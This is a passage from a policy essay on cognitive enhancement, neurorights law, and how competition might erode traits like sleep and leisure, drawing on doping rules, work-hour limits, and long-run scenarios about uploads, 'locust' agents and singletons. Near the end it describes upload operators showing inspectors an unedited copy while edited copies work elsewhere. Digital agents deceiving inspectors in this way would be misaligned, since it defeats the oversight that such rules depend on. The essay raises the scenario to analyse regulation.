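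Article 3(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a binding right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. The earlier American Convention on Human Rights contains a similar right. However, *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) notes that the "precise contours" of the right "still need to be drawn". The Charter also applies mainly to EU institutions, and to national governments when they carry out EU law, so the lawyer couldn't easily use it against a private firm.

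The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. But the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban may not cover a headband that measures it. *Neurodata and European Law* (2026) argues that none of the AI Act, data protection law and medical device rules adequately covers what companies infer from brain data in non-medical products. It attributes this gap to the lack of a single legal concept of the mind as something to protect in its own right.

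In the United States, California and Colorado extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. By August 2026, Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf had counted four states whose consumer privacy laws covered such data. Senators had also proposed a federal bill, the MIND Act, to study the risks and recommend national standards, including on discrimination at work. Even if Congress passes it, binding rules for employers would presumably have to come later. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf observe that employers coercing workers to enhance themselves has received much less attention than employers monitoring them.

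Privacy laws of this kind control what happens to the data the device collects. A worker who refuses to wear it has produced no data for them to protect, and a right over data does not oblige her employer to keep employing her.

### Whether new rights are needed

Many lawyers think existing human rights are enough. According to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* (2026), the dominant view is that rights to bodily integrity, privacy, freedom of thought and autonomy already cover most foreseeable uses of neurotechnology. Bublitz, who helped develop the idea of cognitive liberty, also argues that existing rights can deal with many of the concerns behind neurorights. In an April 2025 resolution, the UN Human Rights Council also favoured applying the existing framework, but acknowledged that the technologies may lack adequate regulation.

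Ligthart and Istace (2025), in *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights*, derive detailed rules for neurotechnology from existing UN treaties. They conclude, for example, that freedom of thought forbids using brain stimulation to make a person change a belief. They also conclude that schools may not watch pupils' brain activity in real time, based on privacy, freedom of thought and the right to health. That would rule out the attention headbands that some Chinese schools tried. Under their rules, a child who resisted a device could also stop its use, even if her parents had agreed to it.

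The Chilean case gives these critics some further support, because the Supreme Court might have reached the same result without the amendment. The court cited the new clause as a direct mandate of protection, but it also relied on general guarantees of integrity and privacy, a statute about consent to research, and the headset's lack of a customs certificate.

Supporters of neurorights reply that the older rights may be too general to prevent unauthorised access to people's minds or manipulation of them. Ligthart and Istace, who work within the existing framework, admit that the rights to mental integrity and freedom of thought are still underdeveloped. A new right could direct judges' attention to the brain. However, *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* also stresses that a legal right is a technical construct that depends on other rights and on the mandates of particular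 institutions. A new right would probably help the lawyer no more than the existing ones if no agency had the power to enforce it.

A different criticism matters more to the lawyer. *Cognitive sovereignty and neuro-justice* (2026) objects that neurorights focus on devices connected to the brain and the data they produce. Social media and personalised AI systems also change people's attention, moods and decisions, without such devices. The same gap affects anyone who doesn't want to outsource their thinking. If the firm told the lawyer to hand half of her thinking to an AI system, as her colleagues do, most courts would probably see an ordinary instruction about office software. Laws on neural data wouldn't apply, because the system never records her brain activity.

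These rules might also not cover a sleep treatment that came as a pill, even though healthy people already use drugs more than any other enhancement. Ligthart and Istace define neurotechnology broadly enough to include chemical stimulation of the nervous system, but their examples are techniques such as electrodes, magnetic fields and ultrasound.

Supporters can fairly answer that cognitive liberty, as Sententia defined it, covers pills and decisions as well as data. But so far legislators have found data easier to protect. A judge can order a company to delete a recording it misused, but if a woman feels she has to give up sleep to compete, it is much harder to say what a judge should order and who should have to obey.

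### A pilot who needs to stay awake

If soldiers held someone down and stimulated her brain to keep her awake, they would break international law. Ligthart and Istace explain that the rights to security and privacy protect people against serious interference with body or mind without their consent. The worst cases can fall under the absolute ban on torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which applies even in emergencies.

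Military orders to enhance are harder to judge, because people who join an army accept that they will have less freedom to refuse. The defence sector is experimenting with brain stimulation to enhance soldiers, according to a Council of Europe briefing. Ligthart and Istace do not cover warfare, which they think needs its own legal approach. But they hold that a state needs free, informed and express consent from the soldiers and police officers it employs before using neurotechnology on them. Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, find "profound gaps" in the law of war. For example, it is unclear how enhancement affects a soldier's legal status as a combatant, or a commander's responsibility for what an enhanced soldier does.

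Even a rule that requires consent can leave a pilot with little choice. The US Air Force has asked pilots to sign a consent form before taking dextroamphetamine on long flights, but a commander could declare a pilot who refused unfit for the mission. The commander may be right to do so, since a pilot who falls asleep endangers other people. But a pilot who often misses missions for refusing will probably find promotion harder.

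A right to refuse a drug would protect a military pilot much better if his commanders also had to consider other ways of planning the mission. Suppose a mission requires thirty hours awake. Hardly anyone could fly it safely without a drug, so the planner has made the drug a requirement without ordering anyone to take it. If a second crew could take over after fifteen hours, the pilot could refuse the drug and still fly, though the air force would have to provide the extra crew.

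### A worker who won't wear the headband

A civilian employer can't use military discipline to make someone take a drug, but it can make her choose between the drug and her job. Employers will probably start with monitoring, because they can defend it as a safety measure. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf describe a study that measured coal miners' brain activity before and after their shifts and found significant differences in cognitive ability. A mining company has good reason to care, since one exhausted miner can get others killed. But the same readings could also show a manager which workers are daydreaming.

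Ligthart and Istace would let employers use neurotechnology only when it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as safety. They also want states to stop employers from monitoring workers' brain activity in real time, because people who know someone is watching may start to censor their own thoughts. These rules would allow a headband that warned only the miner, but not one that reported to the manager. The miner's agreement wouldn't be enough to make the reporting acceptable, because Ligthart and Istace recognise a serious risk of coercion when one party has so much more power.

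The same test could apply to enhancement. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf mention another study, in which magnetic brain stimulation after a night shift reduced mental fatigue in sleep-deprived nurses. A hospital that required this treatment could argue that it protected patients. But if shorter shifts would protect them equally well, the treatment isn't necessary, and a nurse who refused it would have a strong case.

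Fekete similarly concludes that regulators can restrict employers from making enhancement a condition of employment, although he strongly opposes official standards for people's inner lives. He argues that the law should regulate conduct, not minds, and that a government that prescribed how tranquil or ambitious its citizens should be would be practising a form of mind control. He sees an employer's demand for enhancement as an ordinary problem of consent, which regulators can address without deciding what sort of mind anyone should have.

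These are only proposals, so the lawyer would probably have to rely on general employment law. Human rights treaties prohibit discrimination on grounds such as disability, sex, religion and political opinion. She might have a claim if a heart condition made the sleep treatment dangerous or her religion forbade it, but probably not if she just liked sleeping. In most of the United States, employers may dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't specifically forbid. She would have a better chance in the many European countries where employers need a fair reason to dismiss someone, but a court would still have to decide whether refusing the treatment was a fair reason.

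A clear legal ban on making enhancement a condition of employment would be worth having, but a firm could easily get round it. Suppose a law firm required every lawyer to bill 2,900 hours a year. Over 48 working weeks, that is about 60 billed hours a week, which is far easier for someone who sleeps four hours a night than for someone who sleeps eight. The firm could impose this target without mentioning sleep or knowing which lawyers were enhanced.

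Discrimination law in many countries also covers neutral rules like this one, but only if they put a protected group at a disadvantage, and people who decline to enhance are not a protected group. If legislators gave them that status, the firm would have to justify its target, presumably by saying that clients want the work done. The court would then have to decide how much work a firm may reasonably expect from a human being. Judges usually leave that decision to employers and unions, apart from legal limits on working hours.

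### A rival who sleeps less

Now suppose the firm has no target and her colleagues chose the treatment freely. States have a duty to protect people from private acts that damage their human rights, but a colleague who sleeps four hours a night hasn't done anything to her and is exercising the same cognitive liberty that protects her refusal.

Istace and Van Assche (2026) describe the relation between human rights and cognitive enhancement as "a complex dynamic between empowerment and constraint". Fekete cites them among those who defend both the freedom to seek mental alteration and the freedom to refuse it. Under the principles Istace wrote with Ligthart, people are free to buy and use neurotechnology for non-medical purposes, within limits that follow from dignity, democracy, equality, health, privacy and personal integrity. The principles also allow states to monitor the effects of enhancement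 and say that states should take measures to protect equality.

Giving everyone access to the enhancements the rich can buy, the most obvious way to protect equality, could make things worse for people who refuse to enhance. *A Critical Perspective on NeuroRights* (2021) makes this objection to the NeuroRights Foundation's proposed right of access. As enhancement became normal, it would create new standards at work, in education and in social life. People who didn't want it would give in because they couldn't bear to be treated as inferior. Their consent would not be free, so the right of access would conflict with the right to free will, which the Foundation also proposes.

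Such standards might change quickly. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf cite a survey in which more than 90% of Swiss college students were prepared to try new products that raise IQ. People who know the technology seem more hesitant. In another survey, 39% of researchers thought that brain stimulation could be useful to healthy people in real life, but only 8% had used it on themselves for enhancement. Students might also hesitate if they were offered an actual device with its risks.

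Restricting access to enhancement would also have dangers. Fekete warns that if only the wealthy could enhance, they could use their abilities to become wealthier and to influence who may enhance next. The lawyer would then have fewer enhanced rivals, but those rivals might be setting the rules on who may enhance.

For children, the freedom to refuse might disappear. Fekete suggests that if an enhancement became safe, reliable and widely available, and children needed it to lead lives of their own, society might require it, as it requires education. He doesn't think any present technology comes close to meeting these conditions, and he would not allow anyone to prescribe a child's personality. But whether a child needs an enhancement depends partly on how many other children have it, so competition could help make an optional enhancement compulsory.

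Rights might also make enhancement hard to undo. *Consent in flux* reports an argument by Cassinadri and Ienca that removing a brain implant against its user's will violates her mental integrity and psychological continuity, because she loses part of herself along with the device. If they are right, people who had merged with AI could resist being separated from it, even if everyone else came to see the race to enhance as a mistake.

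This is a reason to act before many people have merged. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* proposes holding back non-medical neural implants until researchers understand their effects on the mind. The moratorium is meant to protect users, but while it lasted it would also spare people who didn't want an implant from competing with those who had one. It would do so by restricting the liberty of anyone who wanted one, so a defender of cognitive liberty could reasonably oppose it.

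### The price of refusing

Fekete writes that a choice can be "voluntary in law while becoming expensive in practice". The game in which two lawyers compete for fees worth 10 shows how much a legal right to refuse would help. If her firm may dismiss her for refusing, a lawyer whose rival has enhanced will refuse only if she values the trait she would lose at more than 3.

A law against such dismissals would let her refuse and still get 2. Because enhancing would get her 3, she would refuse if she valued the trait at more than 1. So the law would change the decision of everyone who values the trait at between 1 and 3, which could be many people. Those who value it at less than 1 would enhance anyway, while those who value it at more than 3 would have refused even without the law but would now keep their jobs.

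Yet anyone who refuses still ends up with 2, when she would have had 5 if her rival hadn't enhanced either. Clients paid the missing 3 to the rival, whom they were free to choose. Neither the firm nor the state took it from her. A law that forced clients to hire her, or the rival to share his fees, would regulate their choices as well as protect hers. She loses the money because the rival enhanced himself. Her right to refuse limits only what other people may do to her, so only a rule that also binds him could prevent the loss.

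## What could let costly traits survive?

A rule that bound both the lawyer and her rival would protect her sleep, but she may not need one. Competition eliminates a valued trait only if agents pass on whether they have it, the trait puts them at a competitive disadvantage overall, they have no spare resources to absorb that disadvantage, and nobody can enforce an agreement to protect the trait. Critics of the selection argument have found reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

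### Paying the cost later

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that caring about happiness might put a competitor at almost no disadvantage. He imagined two civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand just as fast as the Locusts if they wait to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to go.

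The Eudaimonians' self-replicating probes would have to carry instructions to do this eventually. A probe already needs AI software, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge, so Shulman supposed the instructions might add only a billionth to its data. Most of the probe's mass would be fuel and machinery, so it might lose only a trillionth of its speed. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance events such as a meteorite collision would make far more difference.

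Costly traits that slightly slow the colonization of space could survive only because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits the time selection has to act. If colonization could continue forever, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the outcome, as the faster probes surrounded the slower ones.

The lawyer could try the same thing by working every evening now and resting when she is rich. If this made her wealth grow by 10% a year instead of 8%, she would have 117 times her starting wealth after fifty years instead of 47 times. But another year of work would look as profitable in the fiftieth year as in the first, so she may never rest unless something ends the competition. Hanson accepted Shulman's reasoning but pointed out that it requires a lot of foresight and self-control, which may be easier to program into a probe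 than to find in a person.

Postponement also protects an aim but not a way of life. Storing an intention to make people happy later takes little space, while an evening off uses hours that could be spent working. If uploads ran the probes, they would have to go without music during the journey.

### Copying a rival's methods

Shulman's argument is an example of what Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values can gain resources by doing whatever their rivals do, and then use those resources differently. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares a utilitarian with an AI that wants only to make paper clips. Each can trade, fight and build exactly as the other does until the last step, when the utilitarian makes happy minds instead of paper clips. The utilitarian's values have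 to last until then, but digital agents can at least copy their values without errors.

Under this assumption, people could also keep traits that would make them bad workers. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost all work in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't need to be good at fighting. If the lawyer owned an AI system that worked all night, she could sleep for eight hours without losing any business.

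There are several exceptions. Christiano grants that people who care less than others about the distant future will end up with less influence over it. Carlsmith adds that agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail human bodies to protect, and may spend resources to prevent value drift while a rival doesn't mind what its successors want. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion, and the winning strategy may involve something the agent considers bad, such as suffering or exploitation.

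That last exception matters most for traits like leisure. If the most profitable strategy is to run copies of the lawyer that never rest, she can't protect rest by adopting it, at least not for the copies. Strategy-stealing works better for goals that an agent can pursue after the competition than for traits that the competition removes.

Carlsmith separates these failures from races that leave everyone worse off. In the lawyers' game, both players would rather have 5 each than 3 each, so both would welcome an enforceable agreement not to enhance. But a rival who cares only about billing more hours has no reason to sign. Carlsmith borrows the name "locusts" for agents like this, which value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even paper clips, would be reluctant to do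 the same.

How much locusts could take depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. A reader who replied to Carlsmith thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders do, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives some reasons to favour defenders. Attacks over longer distances take more resources, and a cloud of dust around a star system would almost certainly destroy anything that arrived at close to the speed of light. If defenders do have the advantage, a settled star system would have the kind of slack the Andaman Islanders had. But whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely, and the most reckless may arrive first. These are guesses, since nobody has fought a war in space, and Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about them.

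### Play as an advertisement

Some valued traits may survive because they help their owners compete. Carlsmith thinks consciousness might come with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself and the world, in which case even ruthless competitors would have it. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and about kindness to the weak, who have little to offer in return.

Play and art might survive because they advertise a person's qualities. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a large, showy tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health. Human dancing, joking and poetry may similarly show fitness, intelligence or spare resources that others can't observe directly. If the lawyer plays the violin well and still wins her cases, clients may infer that she has ability to spare. Bostrom considers whether play, or even consciousness, could survive among uploads because it served as this kind of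 signal. He finds it hard to rule out but gives three replies.

His first reply is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. This is only a partial answer, because uploads would still need to impress employers and allies. His second and better reply is that advanced agents may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. If the violin takes 10% of the lawyer's time and an audit of her error rate costs 1% of her income, a rival who buys the audit instead can charge less. But audits work only for measurable qualities, so displays might last longest as evidence of taste or originality.

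Bostrom's third reply is that a costly display needn't be worth having. At potlatch ceremonies, rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest destroyed great quantities of their own wealth. Gang violence can also be a display. He writes that a future full of signals might resemble the nightingale's song or "the toad's monosyllabic croak". A lawyer who answers emails at three in the morning is also sending a costly signal, in this case of stamina, and employers may find it easier to interpret than a violin sonata.

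### Joining a coalition early

Bostrom doubts that agents who can make alliances would follow the pattern ecologists expect when two species compete for the same resources, in which the less efficient one dies out. In a war over resources, the eudaemonic agents, those that keep experience and enjoyment for their own sake, wouldn't necessarily all be on one side. Coalitions might contain both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents and compete to recruit agents who hadn't yet joined.

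Suppose two coalitions each control 45% of all resources, and eudaemonic agents who belong to neither control the other 10%. Either coalition would offer a lot for their support. A winning human coalition could abandon such allies afterwards, but Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motivations. The eudaemonic agents in the winning coalition would then be safe for good, even if they were unproductive.

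These agents would have to act early, because hardly anyone would need them once they controlled only 0.1%. They would also have to choose the right side. Bostrom expects the conflict to waste resources and probably lives. The survivors' safety would also depend on a technology for binding minds that doesn't exist, and that a victor could use to enslave people.

### Changing what pays

Bostrom would rather avoid the war by changing which traits are rewarded. He observes that no type is fit or unfit in itself, because laws and institutions partly determine who prospers. A society could ban outsourcing of mental functions, but it would lose a lot of output, so he prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Suppose the uploaded lawyer can do a calculation herself for $5 or outsource it for $3. With a tax of $2.50 she would do it herself, but she would still outsource a job on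 which a module saved her $50, a saving she would lose under a ban.

The tax could also stop the keepers of a trait from falling behind. Suppose the keepers and those who have shed the trait each hold half of a country's wealth, and the keepers' wealth grows by 8% a year while the shedders' grows by 10%. If the government took 1% of the shedders' wealth each year and gave it to the keepers, both groups' wealth would grow by 9% and their shares would stay the same. If the shedders held only 1% of the wealth, the tax rate would have to be nearly 2%, because the revenue would add little to the keepers' much larger wealth.

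Bostrom gives three reasons why the market might not preserve costly traits without subsidies, even if people value them and could pay for them themselves. More productive agents might steal from those who keep the traits, or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Those who keep the traits might gradually change their values, or have descendants who don't share them. Or everyone might want agents with these traits to survive but leave others to pay. If a million people each valued their survival at $100, each could give $10 to a fund that guaranteed it and still be better off. But if each gift made only a millionth of the difference, a donor would pay $10 for a personal benefit of a hundredth of a cent.

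A government could solve this at home by making everyone contribute, but rival countries could leave people who give up costly traits untaxed. A rival that did so, had no one who kept those traits, and grew by 10% a year would catch up in about 250 years if it started with a tenth of the taxing country's wealth. It would catch up far sooner if both countries were populated by uploads. This is why Bostrom expects a local power that adopts such policies to lose to its rivals. He concludes that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could control evolution in the long run.

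This conclusion is strongest if richer countries can use their wealth to conquer poorer ones. If defence takes few resources, the taxing country could survive indefinitely with a shrinking share of total resources. Bostrom would still regret the resources that went to those who shed the traits, but the lawyer might be content to live in that country.

### The price of a singleton

A singleton needn't be a world government. Bostrom's examples include a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. A singleton could interfere little in most people's lives and tolerate many agents that never play or rest, since some of them would be useful. It would only have to stop them from taking over the places where eudaemonic agents live. It could govern distant colonies by giving every settler a basic desire to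 obey its laws and to pass that desire on.

That power to instil obedience is also the most frightening part of the proposal. Bostrom grants that a singleton could increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. He treats whether anyone should promote one now as a separate question, even if nothing else would ultimately prevent the loss. A singleton has no competitors, so it could let people sleep without falling behind. For the same reason, if it persecuted them, no foreign army could defeat it and no neighbour could take in refugees. If uploads ran it, its rulers might never die.

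Carlsmith compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Preventing dangerous competitors from arising might also prevent growth and discovery. But he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locusts.

Agreements among several powers might achieve some of this at less risk. Treaties often fail because each side would have to reveal secrets to prove compliance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI delegates could share those secrets with each other, agree on terms, then forget everything except the deal. This would help people who want to cooperate, but a locust would not agree to a treaty.

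### Drug tests

For decades, sport has limited how athletes can alter their bodies to compete, without a world government. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which national governments and the Olympic movement founded in 1999, coordinates a common code, and a UNESCO convention commits states to support it. Elite athletes are few and well known, they have to provide urine or blood when testers ask, and many drugs leave traces in these samples. Athletes who fail a test usually lose their results, and intentional doping normally brings a four-year ban from the most important competitions.

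The lawyers' game shows why exclusion works. Enhancing earns a lawyer 1 more than refusing, whatever her rival does. Suppose her profession banned enhancers for four years, and she would otherwise earn 5 a year. If caught, she would lose 20, so even a 5% chance of detection would cancel the gain. But if she could earn 4 a year elsewhere during the ban, she would lose only 4, and the chance of detection would have to be 25%.

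The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, gave athletes another way to earn money. Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, reports that the organisers paid $250,000 for a win and $1 million for beating a world record. The organisers said that 38 of the 42 competitors had taken banned substances under medical supervision for eight weeks. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, who had competed at four Olympics without winning a medal, swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He also wore a type of suit that the Olympics ban, so the drugs may not explain his time.

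Athletes at the Enhanced Games, which allowed doping, beat only one record. They set 13 personal bests, but the experiment was short and had no proper comparison group. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that three athletes who said they had taken no drugs won events, including the sprinter Fred Kerley. His 9.97 seconds in the 100 metres would have put him last in the Paris Olympic final. Kerley is a former world champion, so his win doesn't show that the drugs were useless to the men he beat, but it does show that allowing doping doesn't immediately leave undoped athletes with no chance.

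An article from Bangor University (2026) argues that results matter to Olympic spectators partly because they believe, rightly or not, that athletes compete on equal terms. This helps anti-doping rules survive. Customers usually lose something when a drug that makes workers more productive is banned, but sports fans may prefer slower races that they consider fair. Clients buying tax advice have no such preference. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers who tried computer games did not offer detectably more for a game when they knew a person had designed it.

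Athletes may find the money harder to resist than the drugs. Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, reports that Armstrong, another of the undoped winners, said eight national-team swimmers had asked him how to enter the next Games, including some world champions or Olympic gold medallists. World Aquatics, swimming's governing body, has called the event a circus, and it can bar people who take part in such events from its own. But the law limits a sports body's power to exclude people. TRACE International's *Wavemakers* (2026) reports that a US jury found World Aquatics liable in January 2026 for organising an illegal boycott of a rival swimming league. The jury awarded the league only $1, and the case wasn't about doping. Even so, a governing body that controls where athletes compete in order to protect them may also be protecting its monopoly, and courts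 have to distinguish the two.

### Compulsory rest

Inspectors can enforce rest rules without examining anyone's body. In the European Union, a lorry driver may normally drive for nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A device called a tachograph records when the lorry moves, and police can check the record at the roadside. Drivers of foreign lorries on the same roads have to obey similar rules, so a haulier can't easily undercut its rivals by hiring tired drivers from abroad. The public also has a reason to support enforcement, since a driver who falls asleep may kill someone else.

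Rest rules for pilots have a similar basis. After a crash near Buffalo killed fifty people in 2009, Congress ordered stricter limits on fatigue. Since 2014, US passenger airlines have had to give pilots ten hours of rest before a duty period, with the opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. Inspectors can't make pilots sleep, but the airline gains nothing if they stay awake. Regulators left out cargo airlines, whose pilots get just as tired but carry fewer people, largely because they judged that the costs would exceed the benefits.

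A limit on hours could protect the lawyer better than a ban on the sleep treatment. If the limit stopped a lone enhancer from taking on extra work, he would still pay 2 for the treatment but get only his usual half of the fees, leaving him with 3 instead of 5. Neither lawyer would have a reason to enhance, and nobody would need to test them. The rule would have to cover work done secretly at home, which is much harder to record than the movement of a lorry. Clients would also lose any real benefit from the extra work.

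### Rules for minds that can be copied

Uploads would lack several features that make these rules enforceable. An athlete has only one body for testers to find, but an upload's operator could show inspectors an unedited copy while thousands of edited ones worked elsewhere. Those copies would need customers, but not the stadiums or official results that athletes depend on. Inspectors with full access could compare an upload with an approved version exactly, which would be more reliable than a blood test, but it would be hard to make sure they had found every copy.

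Limits on working hours would be easy to evade. If the law barred uploads from working more than nine hours a day, an operator could run a copy for eight hours, delete it and start another, so the rule would encourage the practice that removes leisure. Lawmakers would also have to specify whether the limit applied to clock time or to the upload's experienced time. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nine hours in about 32 seconds. If the limit applied to clock time, the upload could work for more than a year of its own time without a break and still comply.

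Merged agents would be easier to find, since each has a human body, but resting the body wouldn't necessarily rest the agent. The lawyer's machine half could keep drafting opinions while she slept. That might suit her if she owned it and it did what she wanted. But a law that limited only human work would make her human half more expensive compared with the machine, giving clients another reason to do without her. Lorry drivers have the same problem with driverless lorries, which don't need to rest.

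Speed would also make regulation difficult. The Olympics began testing for drugs in 1968, but the World Anti-Doping Agency wasn't founded until 1999. A population of uploads that doubled every week could grow from one to more than a billion in thirty weeks.

The hardware would be harder to hide, because billions of uploads would need data centres that take up land and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could use tamper-proof meters to check what the chips run, much as police do with lorries. A law could then require operators to reserve a quarter of each upload's running time for leisure and to keep the same upload running afterwards, so that they couldn't just replace tired copies. But unlike a lorry, which has to use the roads of the country it delivers to, a data centre can serve customers from abroad. Countries with such a law would have to identify and refuse work done in countries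 without one.
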